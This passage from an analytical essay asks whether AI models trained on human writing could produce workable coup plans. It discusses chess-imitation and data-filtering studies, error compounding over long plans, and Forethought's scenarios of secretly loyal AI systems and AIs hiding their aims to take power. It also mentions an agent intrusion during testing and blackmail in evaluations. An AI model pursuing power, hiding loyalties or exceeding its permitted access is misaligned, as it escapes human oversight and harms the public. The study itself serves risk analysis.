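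In practice the gain was smaller than in the made-up example. For the model trained on the weakest players, the share of best moves rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the change mattered a lot. *Chessformer* (2026), a later paper on predicting human moves, fits this account. It found weaker players so inconsistent that even a good model predicted only about half their moves.

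In principle, the incompetence of past plotters is not a reliable safeguard, because a model could combine their correct decisions. Suppose a plan has 20 decisions and each plotter in the text gets each one right 40% of the time. An agent that samples whole plans at random gets all 20 right about once in 90 million draws. If the plotters' mistakes all differ, an agent that takes the most common choice at each decision gets a correct plan on the first attempt, without a judge to evaluate the plans.

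But the vote removes only mistakes that differ from person to person. If most plotters overestimate their support, or most historians leave out the same step, the vote will preserve the error. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar kept the strongest of their three models from outplaying the players it learned from. They think random errors roughly account for the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the gap between 1500 and 2000. They add that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

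The vote also works because the rules of chess are fixed. After about 15 moves, most positions have never occurred before, so the models must have been applying lessons from other positions. Those lessons carry over well because the pieces move the same way in every game. Coups have no fixed rules, so the best tactic in Accra in 1966 may be a bad one in Ankara in 2016.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite problem, a model whose internal state contains more chess knowledge than its play shows. The model is Maia-2, a chess program that imitates players at a chosen rating. The researchers collected over a million positions in which it blunders when imitating weak players and finds the best move when imitating strong ones. They could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from its internal state with about 96% accuracy at every rating, so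 the program still represented the threats when it imitated a beginner who missed them.

Retraining only Maia-2's last layer raised its share of best moves when imitating the lowest-rated players from 14.4% to 82.8%. By analogy, a language model that writes the plan of an ordinary, careless plotter might be able to produce a better one. The analogy is weak because Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and the researchers had picked positions that it already solved when imitating those players. The researchers also knew the best move in each position and could train on it, whereas nobody has a list of correct answers for coups.

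### When the text is missing

The evidence that models depend on particular texts comes from experiments that remove those texts from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats. They listed key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents and, in the stricter version, discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the main training documents, many of them harmless.

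The researchers tested the models on questions about facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge, such as which mutations appeared in a published virus experiment. A model can easily score well on multiple-choice tests like this without knowing the facts. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing. So the researchers also used a stricter version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, while their general knowledge was about as good as that of a model trained on unfiltered text.

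The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to undo. The researchers tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and they resisted this far longer than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about models that can search the web.

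Larger models did worse at filling such gaps by inference, at least among the small models that Rathi and Radford (2026) tested in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one 30th, presumably because documents about other things still contained some medical text. Similarly, GPT-2, which Radford and others trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the few French phrases quoted in them.

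None of these results contradicts the findings of Ruis and colleagues. A model can reason from the facts it has, but it can't deduce a fact that someone has to observe. For example, it can work out the slope of a line it has never seen, because the question gives the numbers and its training text gives the method, but it can't work out which mutation appeared in an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction to explain why filtering works for scientific facts and much less well for toxic behaviour. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while a general tendency doesn't need precise knowledge and is therefore harder to remove.

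The parts of a power grab differ in the same way:

| Part of the plan | Where text holds it | What a model can do without a text that contains the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Almost everywhere | Infer it, since power helps with most goals |
| General method | Many histories and handbooks | Apply it to a new case |
| Precise technical facts | A few specialist documents | Very little, unless somebody supplies the document |
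| Current local facts | Nowhere in the training text | Nothing, until it can observe the situation |

Nobody seems to have tried removing the literature on coups from a model's training text. Doing so would probably have little effect, because the idea that a plotter needs the army appears in so many other places.

### Repairing a plan while carrying it out

An agent can collect some of the current local facts as it acts. It might start with a step as vague as "get into the finance system", try something, read the error message, and try something else. Because it tests each step before the next, as the models in AISI's simulated network did, the total number of attempts it needs is the sum of the attempts at each step rather than their product.

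Experimenting helps more when more of a plan's steps allow a second attempt. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the agent's first idea for each is right 70% of the time. If it could retry none of them, it would succeed about once in 1,250 tries. If it could repeat 15 of the steps in private until they worked, and had only one attempt at each of the other five, such as approaching an officer, its chance would rise to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. A better model that got each of those five right 90% of the time would succeed 59% of the time. Vague written plans are therefore much more useful to an agent that can experiment, but the steps it can't retry are the ones that depend on people.

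Agents have already acted well outside what their developers intended. According to METR, which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. This is poor evidence that a model trained on human text contains workable plans for intrusion, or for anything beyond it, because developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the behaviour in high-scoring attempts is made more likely.

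Suppose a base model would try a certain trick once in a million attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds. After 20 rounds the odds have grown about a millionfold, and the model uses the trick about half the time. Someone watching the finished agent can't tell whether the base model would have tried it once in a million attempts or once in ten. The agent may also have learned things during training that no text describes, since its score came from real or simulated computers rather than from human writing.

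Chess researchers use the same method to try to improve a program once imitation has taken it as far as it can. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts with a program trained to copy a stronger but slower one, then has it play against itself and learn from its wins and losses.

An agent like this no longer has a human-like prior, so we can infer only a limited amount about it from what people have written. But reinforcement learning is also limited, because it needs a task that a computer can score thousands of times. Developers could build a simulated coup, but the simulated officers would behave as the designers assumed officers behave, so an agent that learned to fool them would have learned those assumptions.

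### An army that doesn't need persuading

The most important thing missing from written plans is other people's willingness to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for it. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. In mature democracies soldiers seldom support a coup, because they are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If machines did the soldiers' work and obeyed one person, that person wouldn't have to persuade anyone. The machines wouldn't have to make up the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

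Forethought describes several routes to such a coup. A head of state might get the armed forces to buy systems that put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company might build systems that are secretly loyal to him, and those might then make their successors loyal to him too. Somebody with much better hacking tools than everyone else might seize control of military machines, or a company might secretly build its own force. Conventional coups could also become easier. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have it tell all of them at once that the coup had broad support. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, that message would be most of what the plotters needed.

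Whether a written plan is workable depends on who carries it out. "Occupy the ministry, the airport and the television station" is useless advice for a civilian and risky for a colonel whose men may change sides, but it might be almost enough for somebody with machines that obey. A machine that simply follows orders has no career to lose and doesn't wait to see which side is winning. A 1968 handbook that no layman could follow might therefore work if such machines carried it out, much as Beanstalk's program executed a proposal that no human treasurer would have accepted.

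Forethought's argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and most of the military routes also need fully autonomous machines in wide use. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this would take capabilities far beyond what AI had then. Models have become much better at hacking since, but no country has handed its army over to autonomous machines.

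Forethought worries most about company executives, heads of state and military officials, who are already insiders. An AI system acting for itself would have to control the machines or work through one of these people. Forethought also considers a case in which an insider stages a coup with AI systems that hide their own aims, and the systems then take power from the insider.

Automation also replaces one set of missing facts with another. A plotter no longer needs to know what the garrison thinks, but he needs to know how to get control of its machines, and no coup history covers that. Forethought's scenarios don't explain how to do it either. In one, the head of a government AI project makes every new system secretly loyal to him, and no test detects it. Forethought says it would currently be very hard to hide such a loyalty in a prominent AI system.

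Governments could also design the machines to refuse. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, dividing control so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup, and buying the machines from several suppliers. Such rules would restore some of the protection that soldiers now provide. A government in a crisis might skip them, which is one of Forethought's main worries.

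### Mistakes that nobody notices

An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices it. If 2% of its steps contain a mistake that it misses, a plan of 100 steps has about a 13% chance of containing no such mistake, and a plan of 500 steps has about a 1 in 24,000 chance. If the agent learned to catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, the chance for 500 steps would rise to 37%. Errors do compound over a long plan, as sceptics say, but the result depends heavily on how well the agent checks its work, which developers are working hard to improve.

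Some mistakes are hard to notice however carefully the agent checks. A computer usually reports that a command has failed, but an officer who pretends to join a plot gives the same answer as one who means it, and the agent may not find out until the day of the attempt.

No AI agent is publicly known to have carried out a plan that depended on many people's loyalty over months. The evidence covers only separate parts of such a plan, such as persuading strangers, taking over simulated networks and blackmailing a fictional employee. Nobody has shown a single agent combining these parts into a seizure of power, and doing so would bring back the problem of stages that conflict with one another. The lack of a demonstration is limited reassurance, because no responsible laboratory would run the full experiment and the partial results have improved within months.

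A plan for a small power grab is much more likely to be free of mistakes. Taking over a committee or a company department may require only a handful of steps. At the same 2% rate of unnoticed mistakes per step, a five-step plan has about a 90% chance of containing none.
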